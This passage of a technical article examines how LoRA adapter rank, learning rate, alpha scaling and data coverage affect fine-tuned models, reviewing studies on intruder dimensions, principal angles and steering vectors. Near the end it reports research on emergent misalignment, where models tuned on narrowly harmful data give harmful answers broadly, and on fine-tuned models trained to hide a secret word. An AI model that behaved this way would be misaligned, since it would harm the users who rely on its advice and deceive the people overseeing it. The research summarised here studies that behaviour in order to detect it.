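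The outputs collapsed in both studies, but neither establishes that the hidden states did too. *Structure Over Scale* computed the effective rank of the weight updates, not of the hidden states, and Hong and colleagues evaluated how well the robots completed their tasks. A model can give the same answer to every question while its hidden states remain varied. Suppose that before tuning, no other answer ever leads a particular answer by more than 5 points, and tuning adds 10 points to that answer's score on every input. The model then always gives that answer, even if its hidden states vary as much as before. Measuring the hidden states of the rank-64 and rank-128 models on a held-out probe set would show whether the representations had collapsed or only the answers.

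## Data coverage, learning rate and adapter rank varied one at a time

Capacity measurements suggest that 50 reports are unlikely to fill a rank-16 adapter, but they don't show what limits a particular model. Identifying the limit requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed, as two 2026 studies did with LoRA. Both scored the models' answers but didn't measure how fine-tuning changed the hidden states, so they can show what limited performance but not whether the representations had collapsed.

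### Rank and examples in a spatial-reasoning task

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on two kinds of question. Reference-frame questions give the map positions of an observer and a landmark and ask whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. StepGame questions, which have ten levels of difficulty, state the relative positions of several agents and ask where one is relative to another. Most adapters started from Qwen3.5-0.8B with a public patch, a small edit to the weights that stops the model from looping without answering.

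The full training set had 7,168 examples, each with a worked solution as well as an answer. Every adapter covered all 24 layers and used the same learning rate and batch size. Yang and colleagues tested them on 128 reference-frame and 200 StepGame questions:

| Adapter | Training examples | Reference frame | StepGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (patched model) | 0 | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Rank 16 | 7,168 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
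| Rank 1 | 7,168 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Rank 16 | 1,792 | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Rank 16 | 448 | 95.8% | 90.7% |
| Rank 16, answers only | 7,168 | 23.7% | 12.2% |

Each score is an average over three seeds, but the seeds only varied how the finished model sampled its answers. Yang and colleagues trained each adapter once, so the 4.3-point lead of rank 1 over rank 16 on StepGame could be due to chance in training. The main result doesn't depend on that lead, because a nearly perfect score at rank 1 shows that these tasks did not need a higher rank.

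The comparison of dataset sizes avoids a flaw in the early BERT experiments, where smaller datasets also meant shorter runs. At the first checkpoint (384 steps), the adapter trained on 448 examples had seen each one about 14 times, while the adapter trained on 7,168 had not finished its first pass.

Removing the worked solutions did far more harm than removing 94% of the examples. The answers-only adapter did worse on StepGame than the patched model with no adapter. Yang and colleagues did not search for a better learning rate for it, so the result doesn't prove that worked solutions are always necessary. They did rule out that the solutions merely taught the model to finish its answers. When they trained an adapter on solutions with consistently wrong conclusions, it gave the expected wrong answer to 325 of the 328 questions.

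The adapters also lost a skill that the training data didn't cover. The patched model correctly identified which of two points was closer to a third in 94% of map questions, and in 92% of questions that gave the same numbers as product prices and weights. Three adapters trained on the full dataset, including the rank-1 adapter, scored between 0% and 2%. They applied the StepGame method to the distance questions and often answered "upper-right" when the choice was between B and C.

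This looks like representational collapse, but, as Yang and colleagues also caution, a model that follows the wrong procedure may still represent distances correctly. A fresh linear probe on the adapted model's hidden states could help settle the question, but they probed only the patched model. They also didn't run the distance questions on the adapters trained with 448 and 1,792 examples, so the effect of scarce data on this loss is unknown.

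### Coverage is not the number of examples

The same study shows that data coverage, the share of a task's variety included in the training examples, can matter more than the number of examples. Yang and colleagues trained one adapter on the usual 5,120 StepGame problems but took them all from levels 1 to 5. It scored 42% on levels 6 to 10, compared with 93% for the adapter trained on every level.

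The adapter trained on 448 examples had only 320 StepGame problems among them, 32 from each level. It averaged fewer than 19 errors on the whole StepGame test, so it scored at least 81% on the 100 questions from levels 6 to 10, even if all the errors fell there. On this task, training on 320 problems from the full range worked better than training on 5,120 from the easier half.

Leaving combinations of heading and answer out of training reduced accuracy more than leaving out sentence templates. An adapter trained without 46 of the 196 templates scored 82% on questions that used the missing templates, compared with 95% for an adapter trained on all of them. Two adapters trained without four of the 16 combinations of heading and answer scored 50% and 33% on the missing combinations, compared with 100% when training included them. Their training data still contained every heading and every answer.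 One adapter correctly wrote that south is to the right of someone facing east, but then answered that it was behind them, as it would be for someone facing north.

The most useful additions to the incident-report set are therefore likely to be reports that combine the new hazard with different sites, equipment and outcomes.

### Ten times more data, or four times the rank

Fireworks AI, a company that sells fine-tuning, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B using three synthetic tasks with automatic checks. In the first task, placement, the model arranges components along a line to keep the wiring short, and a single broken constraint makes the whole answer invalid.

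At first, LoRA produced far fewer valid answers than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 changed LoRA's share of valid answers by one percentage point, or three of the 300 test problems. Rank also made little difference with a second dataset and training seed. Training on ten times more unique data for the same 6,000 steps roughly doubled LoRA's share of valid answers and halved the gap to full fine-tuning.

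On a second test set, the rank-32 adapter scored 76.33% at its default learning rate, and full fine-tuning scored 83.00%. Raising the adapter's learning rate, with the same data and number of steps, reduced the difference to 0.33 points. The uncertainty is several points either way, so the two methods may still differ.

Fireworks attributes the benefit of the extra data to coverage, but training also repeated each example one-tenth as often, so the placement experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Repetition itself can do harm. In one of the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's score for following general instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition can also help.

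The program-execution task tests coverage more directly. The model had to run short programs in an invented language and report every intermediate state. Longer programs stored values in register positions that had never appeared in training. Randomising the starting positions in the training programs improved full fine-tuning by 34.38 points and LoRA by 3.91. Since full fine-tuning has no rank limit, adapter size can't explain its large gain.

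### A 31-point gap from the learning rate

After Fireworks tuned the learning rates for program execution, LoRA got every intermediate state right in 475 of 480 traces, and full fine-tuning did so in 474. In an early comparison before this tuning, with 10,000 training examples, full fine-tuning had led by 31 points on the same measure, which made it look as if LoRA needed more data to learn the same rule. The best learning rate for LoRA was 80 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, compared with the factor of 10 that Schulman's team found.

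A researcher who tests only one learning rate can easily blame the adapter's rank for a problem the learning rate caused. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tracked the loss on sentence pairs whose labels human annotators disagreed about. The loss rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning, and Steele attributed the rise to LoRA's low rank. However, every run used a learning rate of 0.00002, which may have been much too low for LoRA. In Qwen2.5-3B, the loss also rose more at rank 16 (by 0.131) than at rank 4 (by 0.098). If low rank were the cause, the loss should have risen less at rank 16.

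### How to read a flat rank curve

If adapters of several ranks score the same on new examples, the smallest may already have enough capacity for the task, in which case nothing needs to change. But the training data may instead lack information the task requires. An adapter of any rank would then fail to learn it, and the model would need different data.

In Fireworks' program-execution tests, every rank from 1 to 64 scored between 99.17% and 100% on programs of up to eight instructions, like those in training. These scores left almost no room for improvement, so the flat curve indicated spare capacity. Scores were lower on longer programs with unfamiliar register positions. Broader training data improved them, but higher ranks brought no consistent improvement.

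A score that stays flat and well below the best possible as rank increases is a reason to broaden the data and then test rank again. Fireworks ran its placement rank test before adding data, when poor coverage could have hidden a shortage of rank. The later success of the tuned rank-32 adapter makes a large shortage unlikely, but comparing ranks 32 and 128 again on the broader data would test this directly.

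Training loss is a poor guide to the effect of adapter rank. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on one weight matrix of an image model. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, training loss fell from 0.114 to 0.058 as the rank rose, but test accuracy only increased from 72.4% to 73.1%. The larger adapters fit the training images more closely but learned little more that applied to new ones.

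### Why α should not be ignored when the rank changes

A rank curve can also be flat or steep because changing the rank changes the size of the updates. If α stays fixed while the rank goes from 32 to 128, the multiplier α/r falls to a quarter. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, showed that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks, and argued for dividing by √r instead. A larger adapter scaled by α/r might therefore look no better only because it has learned more slowly.

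Raising α in proportion to the rank keeps the multiplier constant, but it doesn't keep the update constant, because BA now adds up more pieces. The formula for LoRA's first step shows the size of the effect. Writing s for α/r, the average first update over random starts is proportional to s²r with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient, which removes one factor of s and leaves sr. Going from rank 32 to rank 128 at the same learning rate then has these effects:

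| Choice of α | α/r | First update, plain gradient descent | First update, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 64 | 2 → 0.5 | 0.25 times as large | Same size |
| Proportional to √r (64 → 128) | 2 → 1 | Same size | 2 times as large |
| Proportional to r (64 → 256) | 2 → 2 | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |

No choice of α keeps the update the same size with both optimisers, and the first step doesn't determine the rest of training. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that the best α does not grow in proportion to rank, and that the usual values are too small. On this account, LoRA needs a high learning rate because α is too low. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) warns that a learning rate tuned at one rank can be wrong at another. The safest way to compare ranks is to tune the learning rate separately at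 each one and compare the best results.

Fireworks found a clear benefit from rank on only one task, register allocation, in which the model assigns a processor's storage locations so that values in use at the same time never share one. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 increased the share of valid answers by eight percentage points on 400 test problems and made the answers more efficient. On a separate set of 60 problems, the share rose from 83.33% to 90.00%, a difference of only four valid answers.

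Fireworks kept α/r at 2 so that only capacity would change. But if both ranks used the same learning rate, the calculation above implies that the rank-128 adapter's first update was still about four times larger than the rank-32 adapter's. Since a higher learning rate had also helped on placement, part of the eight points may come from larger updates. Fireworks acknowledges that it has not run the data and learning-rate checks for this task. Training the rank-32 adapter at several higher learning rates would be a first check that takes little compute.

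The spatial-reasoning study used a multiplier of 20 at both ranks, so the rank-1 adapter probably started with much smaller updates than the rank-16 adapter. The rank-1 adapter still succeeded, so this difference doesn't undermine the conclusion that rank 1 was enough.

The opposite choice, a fixed α, may explain an odd result at Baseten. In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) used α = 32 at every rank. After 5,000 examples of clinical notes, training loss was worse at higher ranks, so a comparison that stopped then would have favoured a lower rank. After 25,000, higher ranks had the better loss, by about 0.009 nats for each doubling of the rank. Kirkby and O'Neill suggest that the higher ranks were still learning at 5,000 examples, and note that a fixed α affects the effective learning rate.

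### When a change helps, is it the cause?

If changing only the data improves the result, the old data were limiting performance under those conditions. Other factors may also have been limiting it, and a different change might have fixed the problem too. For example, BERT's failed runs recovered with more training steps, but resetting its top layers helped almost as much without any extra steps.

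Fireworks' last experiment shows how several causes can overlap. Fireworks trained one adapter on all three tasks in the 6,000 steps it had previously used for one, so each task got about a third of the usual training. The rank-32 adapter was 11.25 points behind full fine-tuning. A higher learning rate closed 5.61 points of that gap, and raising the rank to 128 then closed another 1.35, leaving 4.29.

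These figures don't measure how much of the gap each factor caused. The 1.35 points are the gain from a higher rank after the learning rate had been tuned, and that gain could differ at another learning rate. At a lower learning rate, the rank-128 adapter scored 12.05 points below its original result. When Fireworks instead tripled the number of steps, so that each task got its usual amount of training, neither a higher rank nor full fine-tuning beat the rank-32 adapter. Too little training on each task could therefore explain the original gap just as well as a low learning rate or a low rank. The 6,000-step comparison used only one seed.

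### Experiments that cross data and rank

Changing one factor at a time can't show whether its effect depends on the others. A crossed experiment tests every combination, such as each rank with each dataset size. The largest one for LoRA is Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, which appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference. They fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on translation and summarisation, using ranks from 4 to 128 and datasets of 8,000 to 100,000 examples, and averaged three runs on different random samples. They then fitted the test loss with the formula

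loss = E + A / (rᵃ nᵇ)

where r is the rank, n is the number of examples, and E is the loss that remains however large r and n become. The fitted exponents a and b give the change in the rest of the loss over the full range of each factor:

| Task | Rank 4 → 128 | 8,000 → 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Rises 0.6% | Falls 18.5% |
| English–Chinese translation | Falls 1.5% | Falls 6.1% |
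| Summarisation | Falls 0.1% | Falls 7.3% |

On every task, more data helped much more than a higher rank. But the experiments used the same learning rate at every rank and did not divide BA by r, so a rate that suited rank 4 may have been too high for rank 128. The formula assumes that raising the rank has the same proportional effect at every dataset size, so it can't describe a small adapter that matches larger ones on small datasets but falls behind on large ones, as ranks 1 and 4 did in Kirkby and O'Neill's tests with 30,000 examples. Even the smallest dataset in these experiments was 160 times the size of the incident-report set.

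Batch size can also distort such comparisons. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that models trained on larger datasets could use larger batches without losing accuracy, so using the same batch size throughout may favour some dataset sizes over others.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues crossed rank with coverage instead, and kept the number of examples at 17,526. They tuned one matrix of a text encoder on MNLI, the set of sentence pairs from the BERT experiments. First they sorted the examples into eight groups per label according to how each would change the adapted matrix. One training set drew equally from the groups. In the other, the largest group supplied 55% of a label's examples and the smallest 0.2%. All runs lasted 50 epochs, so the number of steps was the same too:

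| Rank | Test accuracy, balanced groups | Test accuracy, uneven groups | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.5% | 58.4% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 60.3% | 59.2% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 60.8% | 59.5% | 1.4 |
| 64 | 61.3% | 60.2% | 1.1 |

These are single runs, but balanced data also had higher validation accuracy than uneven data at all six ranks tested with three seeds each. Uneven data gave a lower training loss at every rank, so a researcher who compared only training loss would have chosen the dataset with lower validation accuracy.

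Zhang, Fang and colleagues see rank and coverage as partial substitutes. In their theory, poor coverage makes the loss much more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others, and extra rank helps training avoid getting stuck. If r* is the rank of the best solution, and β and α are here the largest and smallest curvature of the loss along the relevant directions, training has no bad local minima when

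r / r* > (2δ / (1 − δ))², with δ = (β − α) / (β + α)

The guarantee holds for any rank above r* when the largest curvature is twice the smallest, but it requires a rank more than nine times r* when the largest is four times the smallest. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, and training may succeed without the guarantee.

According to the theory, a higher rank can make training easier even when the solution needs few directions. This may explain why, in a related test on the full MNLI training set, rank 256 beat rank 64 by 1.4 points even though about eight directions held 99% of the squared size of the rank-256 update.

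The crossed results give less support to the idea that rank specifically makes up for poor coverage. The gap between balanced and uneven data barely changed with rank on the MNLI test set, and on QNLI, the question-answering dataset, it grew from 5.50 points at rank 16 to 6.79 at rank 64. Rank and coverage look like two separate limits. Compared with uneven data at rank 4, balancing the groups gained 1.2 points, raising the rank to 64 gained 1.9, and doing both gained 3.0. A researcher who tried only one of these changes would have seen an improvement and could easily have concluded that they had found the whole cause.

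## Directions orthogonal to those of the base model

The experiments that varied data and rank scored only the models' answers, so they do not show whether a near-zero cosine after fine-tuning indicates too little data, too low a rank or no problem at all. Researchers have found nearly orthogonal directions in the weights and hidden states of LoRA-tuned models and in models trained from scratch, and several of these models worked well.

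### Intruder dimensions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for new directions in the weight matrices themselves. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The uᵢ and vᵢ are called singular vectors. The uᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The pieces with the largest σᵢ have the most influence on the output.

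Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten strongest singular vectors of each tuned matrix and compared each one, y, with every singular vector of the original matrix. They called y an intruder dimension if

largest |cos(y, uᵢ)| < ε

with the threshold ε often set at 0.5. In other words, an intruder is a strong direction in the tuned matrix that closely matches no single direction in the old one.

A vector can be nearly orthogonal to every uᵢ, even though together they span the whole space, because its squared cosines with them only have to add up to 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the old directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. An intruder can therefore lie within the space the base model used. At a threshold of 0.5, an equal mixture of five old directions also counts as an intruder, although its cosine with each of them is 0.447, which is not close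 to orthogonal.

LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on mathematics produced none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. Low rank appears to cause intruders directly, although later results complicate that explanation.

### Why rank alone does not explain intruders

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. A weak update in a random direction blends into the existing singular vectors. Past a certain strength, it stands out as a new one. For each matrix, they predict the critical scale as

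s* = θ / (γσ₁)

where θ is a threshold computed from the original matrix, γ is the LoRA multiplier α/r, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA. If θ is 3 and the adapter's strongest direction has strength γσ₁ = 2, then s* is 1.5. The adapter would have to be 50% stronger to create an intruder. A value below 1 means that the adapter should already have created one.

The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of the matrices scanned. Using each adapter's median measured value as the prediction for all its matrices did about as well, at 83%, but this requires the measurements first and can't be used to identify which matrices are at risk. The formula identified them well, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

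On this account, full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its update over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the update had a participation ratio of about 385, and its strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% of the threshold. LoRA puts a similar amount of change into at most r directions, and the product BA can concentrate it further. If B and A each amplify one direction four times as much as another, and those directions line up, BA amplifies it sixteen times as much. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of strong intruders fell sharply.

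Raising the rank does not always reduce intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% to 91% as the rank went from 8 to 256, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite trend in RoBERTa. The difference probably comes from the size of the updates. Both teams set α to 2r, but Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, which keeps the first Adam update the same size. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate at 0.0002, so the first update grew in proportion to the rank.

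Other settings mattered as much as rank:

| Change | Held fixed | Effect on intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate halved | Mistral-7B, rank 256 | Share of matrices affected fell from 91% to 27% |
| α lowered from 128 to 8 | RoBERTa, rank 64 | Few or none became many |
| Base model changed from Mistral-7B to OLMo-2-7B | Rank 256, same recipe | Share of matrices affected fell from 91% to 0% |

The evidence suggests that data scarcity doesn't cause intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on parts of MNLI, larger parts produced more intruders, whereas scarcity should have had the opposite effect. At rank 1, the number hardly depended on the amount of data. But the experiment can't separate the effect of data from that of training length. The recipe set a maximum number of epochs, so larger datasets probably also meant more steps, and intruders grow stronger as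 training continues.

The number of intruders was also nearly the same across five random seeds, even though the seed can influence which directions an adapter learns.

### Scaling intruders down

To test whether intruders do harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each affected matrix and multiplied its singular value by λ. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They then measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, which is the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining:

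| Model and task | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | 28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | 0.7 | −0.9% | 7.0% |

Reducing λ slightly usually removed a good part of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy. The rank-16 mathematics adapter lost much more accuracy when λ fell to 0.3, so its intruders contributed to accuracy as well as to forgetting.

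Shuttleworth and colleagues also scaled down neighbouring singular vectors inherited from the base model, and forgetting increased, so the benefit does not come from shrinking just any strong direction. It may still be that shrinking any part of the adapter's change helps by bringing the model closer to the original. Comparing the result with an equal reduction spread over the whole adapter would test this simpler explanation.

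Xie and Alanwar came closer to that comparison. They strengthened an adapter either in the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds or in those predicted to be below, keeping the total size of the added change equal. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the change went into the matrices above threshold, but only to 39 when it went into the others. In Qwen and Llama models, the damage was only about 1.5 times greater above threshold. Lowering α separately for each matrix worked no better as a remedy than lowering it by the same amount everywhere. Intruders may well show where the damage happens, but reducing the strength of the whole update prevents most of it.

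Forgetting also has causes other than intruders. Full fine-tuning on a single task generally caused more forgetting than LoRA, although it produced almost no intruders. But when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, and each new adapter added its own intruders, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

*OPLoRA* (2025) uses orthogonality to prevent forgetting. It places a fixed projection on each side of BA so that the update is orthogonal to the k strongest directions of the original matrix. The matrix then gives the same output as before for an input along any of those directions. OPLoRA avoids overlap with the old directions because it treats that overlap as harmful, whereas the intruder studies treat a lack of overlap as the warning sign. The two views are compatible if the harm comes from the strength of a new direction rather than its orthogonality.

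### The same angle at four ranks

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* compared features instead of weights and found that rank had little effect on orthogonality. The study tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32, then ran the same texts through the base and tuned models and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other.

For each rank and layer, the study trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. The study used principal angles to compare each new dictionary with a public one built from the base model's hidden states. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between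 the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on.

For the 256 strongest directions in each dictionary, the average angle was close to 74° at every rank:

| Rank | Average angle, layer 5 | Average angle, layer 38 | Active features per token, layer 38 | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.3° | 74.6° | 30.3 | 1.127 |
| 8 | 74.0° | 74.7° | 33.7 | 1.095 |
| 16 | 73.0° | 74.2° | 35.0 | 1.049 |
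| 32 | 73.0° | 74.4° | 41.7 | 0.991 |

The data, number of epochs, learning rate and seed were the same throughout. Increasing the rank eightfold changed the angle by about one degree at most in these two layers. The angle should have fallen noticeably if a shortage of rank had forced the adapters into unrelated directions. The higher-rank adapters also used more features in the late layer and fitted the training data better.

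The result is evidence against rank as the cause of the angle, at least between ranks 4 and 32. LoRA could still be the cause, because every adapter changed only the attention matrices and had the usual random initialization, and even rank 32 is less than 1% of the model's width of 3,584. Testing a fully fine-tuned model would show whether something about LoRA other than rank produces the angle. The study used only one dataset, so it provides no evidence about data scarcity.

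The angle itself is less remarkable than it looks. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived how principal angles between large random subspaces are distributed. For two random subspaces with k dimensions each in a space of d dimensions, the smallest angle θ satisfies approximately

cos²θ = 4a(1 − a), where a = k/d

With k = 256 and d = 3,584, a is 1/14, and unrelated subspaces would have a smallest angle of about 59° and an average angle of 76.6°. The study's overall average of 73.7° is only about three degrees lower. Unrelated subspaces would also be expected to have no angles below 20°, a result the study presents as evidence of separation.

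The interpretation of these angles depends on how many directions are compared. The study reports that the average stayed within two degrees of these values for subspaces of 64 to 512 dimensions. Random 64-dimensional subspaces would have an average angle of 83.5°, so an angle near 74° would mean that the strongest directions in the two dictionaries are related. At 512 dimensions, the random average is 70.5°, so the same angle would mean that the subspaces are slightly farther apart than random ones. A single figure of 74° therefore can't support a general claim that LoRA works in a separate space.

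*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* also lacks a baseline comparison between two autoencoders trained separately on the same base model, which it lists as a priority for future work. Those autoencoders might also learn dictionaries that differ by a large angle. The study could not test what the new directions do either, because its tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts.

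### Low-rank pre-training on the same data

A fixed-adapter experiment varies the data and keeps the adapter the same. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, did roughly the reverse. They trained language models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, using ordinary training and five low-rank methods. At each size, every method used the same corpus and token budget, so differences in the data can't explain differences between the models.

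The methods differed in more than rank, though. Some restrict the optimiser's updates, others change the form of the weight matrices, and each was run with the hyperparameters from its original paper. The experiment therefore compares whole training recipes on fixed data.

The clearest case of orthogonality was CoLA, a method unrelated to the grammar dataset of the same name. It replaces each large weight matrix with two thin ones and a nonlinear step between them. At 350 million parameters, the hidden states of the CoLA model and the ordinarily trained model had a cosine similarity near zero at every layer, yet their perplexities on new text were almost equal, at 19.58 and 19.43. CoLA scored much higher on one reading-comprehension test (55.5 against 45.4) and slightly lower on a grammar test (78.2 against 79.5).

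Similar hidden states did not guarantee a good model. ReLoRA, which repeatedly merges small adapters into the weights and starts new ones, produced the hidden states closest overall to those of ordinary training, but it had by far the worst perplexity, 29.99.

The near-zero cosine may be weak evidence about the effects of low rank. There is no reason to expect two models trained from scratch to use the same coordinates for the same information. If the offsets that each model's hidden states share across texts point in unrelated directions, most of the cosines will be near zero whatever the texts mean. Shivagunde and colleagues trained each method once at each size. A second ordinary model trained with a different seed would show how much of CoLA's difference comes from separate training alone.

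This matters less for a fine-tuned model, which starts from the base model and inherits its coordinates. A cosine between directions in the two models is therefore easier to interpret, but it still doesn't measure whether the fine-tuned model works.

### A rank-1 adapter with a cosine of 0.04

Research on emergent misalignment provides a more direct test, because it compares two directions that produce the same behaviour in one model. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction for this behaviour in Qwen-14B in the usual way, from harmful and harmless answers. Adding this direction to the original model's hidden states made it give harmful answers, and removing it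 from misaligned models largely restored normal behaviour. Directions taken from models tuned on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another.

The team also caused misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The output of such an adapter is

(a·x) b

where x is the input, and a and b are the only row of A and column of B. The adapter can therefore add only one direction, b, in varying amounts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses how b compares with the main misalignment direction. Their cosine was only 0.04.

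Comparing individual columns of B is misleading for adapters of rank above 1. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that many different pairs of B and A give the same product. For example, swapping the first two columns of B and the first two rows of A leaves BA unchanged. If those columns are orthogonal, the cosine between the old and new first columns is zero, even though the adapter is identical. Comparing the subspaces that the columns span avoids this problem. It doesn't arise at rank 1, because b can change only in length and sign.

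In Qwen-14B, which has a width of 5,120, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√5,120, or 0.014. A cosine of 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations above zero, and fewer than 1% of random pairs would be that far from zero in either direction. The two directions may therefore be weakly related, but the cosine alone leaves this doubtful, because cosines between unrelated directions in hidden states probably vary more than this baseline assumes.

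Their effects are better evidence of a connection. When the team added each direction separately, the resulting changes grew more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. The changes from random directions were much less alike.

The adapter's direction, b, may contain a small part of the main direction along with a lot of irrelevant variation. When the team removed the main direction from b at layer 24, misalignment fell by 30%. The cosine between the two directions is 0.04, so the removed component makes up only 0.16% of b's squared length, and a very small overlap may have a large effect. Removing the main direction from the hidden states at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%, which suggests that b also acts through other directions.

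Alternatively, later layers may produce the same output from different directions. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but adding either one raises the sum by 1, so the model's later behaviour would be the same.

The two directions also describe different stages of the computation. The adapter's b is what one layer writes, while the main direction is the average difference in the states that result from every change up to that layer. The rank-1 adapter changed the behaviour, so a low cosine between the two directions does not mean that training failed or that the adapter had too little capacity.

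### Testing what an orthogonal direction does

Orthogonal directions can do the same work, so a cosine near zero needs a functional test beside it. Such a test changes the hidden states along a direction and measures the effect on later layers or on the model's answers. For a small change along a vector v,

change in output ≈ Jv

where J is a matrix giving the sensitivity of each output to each entry of the hidden state. Two vectors v and w have nearly the same effect when J(v − w) is close to zero, whatever the angle between them. J varies from text to text, so the test needs many texts.

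Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each trait, they computed one vector as the difference between two means and another as the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. When added to the hidden states, the two vectors produced texts whose average trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

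This supports the argument, but the two effects could also be similar because neither vector did much. In the pair with a cosine of −0.54, the vectors point in partly opposite directions, so if one strongly increased positive sentiment, the other would be expected to reduce it, yet the scores were similar. Comparing both scores with the unmodified model's score shows whether either vector had an effect.

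Their second test has a different weakness. They added random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to the original vector and found little change in behaviour. If the original vector has a length of 10, its cosine with the combined vector is still 0.995, so the test shows only that a small change to the vector has little effect on behaviour. A stronger test would add an orthogonal vector as long as the original, which would lower the cosine to 0.71.

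For the new incident category, the researcher can run both kinds of test on the held-out probe set. Adding the new direction and the "safety incident" direction in turn, at the same length and layer, shows whether they push the model towards the same answers. Random directions of that length provide the baseline. The researcher can also remove a direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and h is a hidden state, then

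h′ = h − (h·u)u

has no component left along u. If the model stops recognising the new category after this change, but not after the removal of a random direction, it was relying on u.

| Result | Likely meaning of the cosine of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Both directions have the same clear effect | The model has two routes to similar behaviour, and the angle is not a fault |
| Only the new direction affects recognition of the new category | The model uses a separate direction for it, which may be appropriate or may reflect a shortcut such as a shared template |
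| The new direction has no more effect than a random one | The estimate may be poor, or the model may not use that direction |

In the last case, the researcher should check the estimate of the direction before concluding that the adapter is the cause, because an estimate from 50 examples can have a large error.

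## Targeted change and general drift after narrow fine-tuning

Adding or removing a direction can show whether a model uses it, but not what else training changed. The direction for the new incident category may have moved because the model learned about the new hazard, or because training shifted the hidden states for all text. To tell which, a researcher can run the base and tuned models on text unrelated to the training subject, such as recipes. A change is targeted if it appears only on incident reports, and general drift if it also appears on recipes. The researcher can measure this drift and subtract it.

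### A trace of the training subject in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states on unrelated text so consistently that the change reveals the training subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences.

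The team ran each tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states at each position j:

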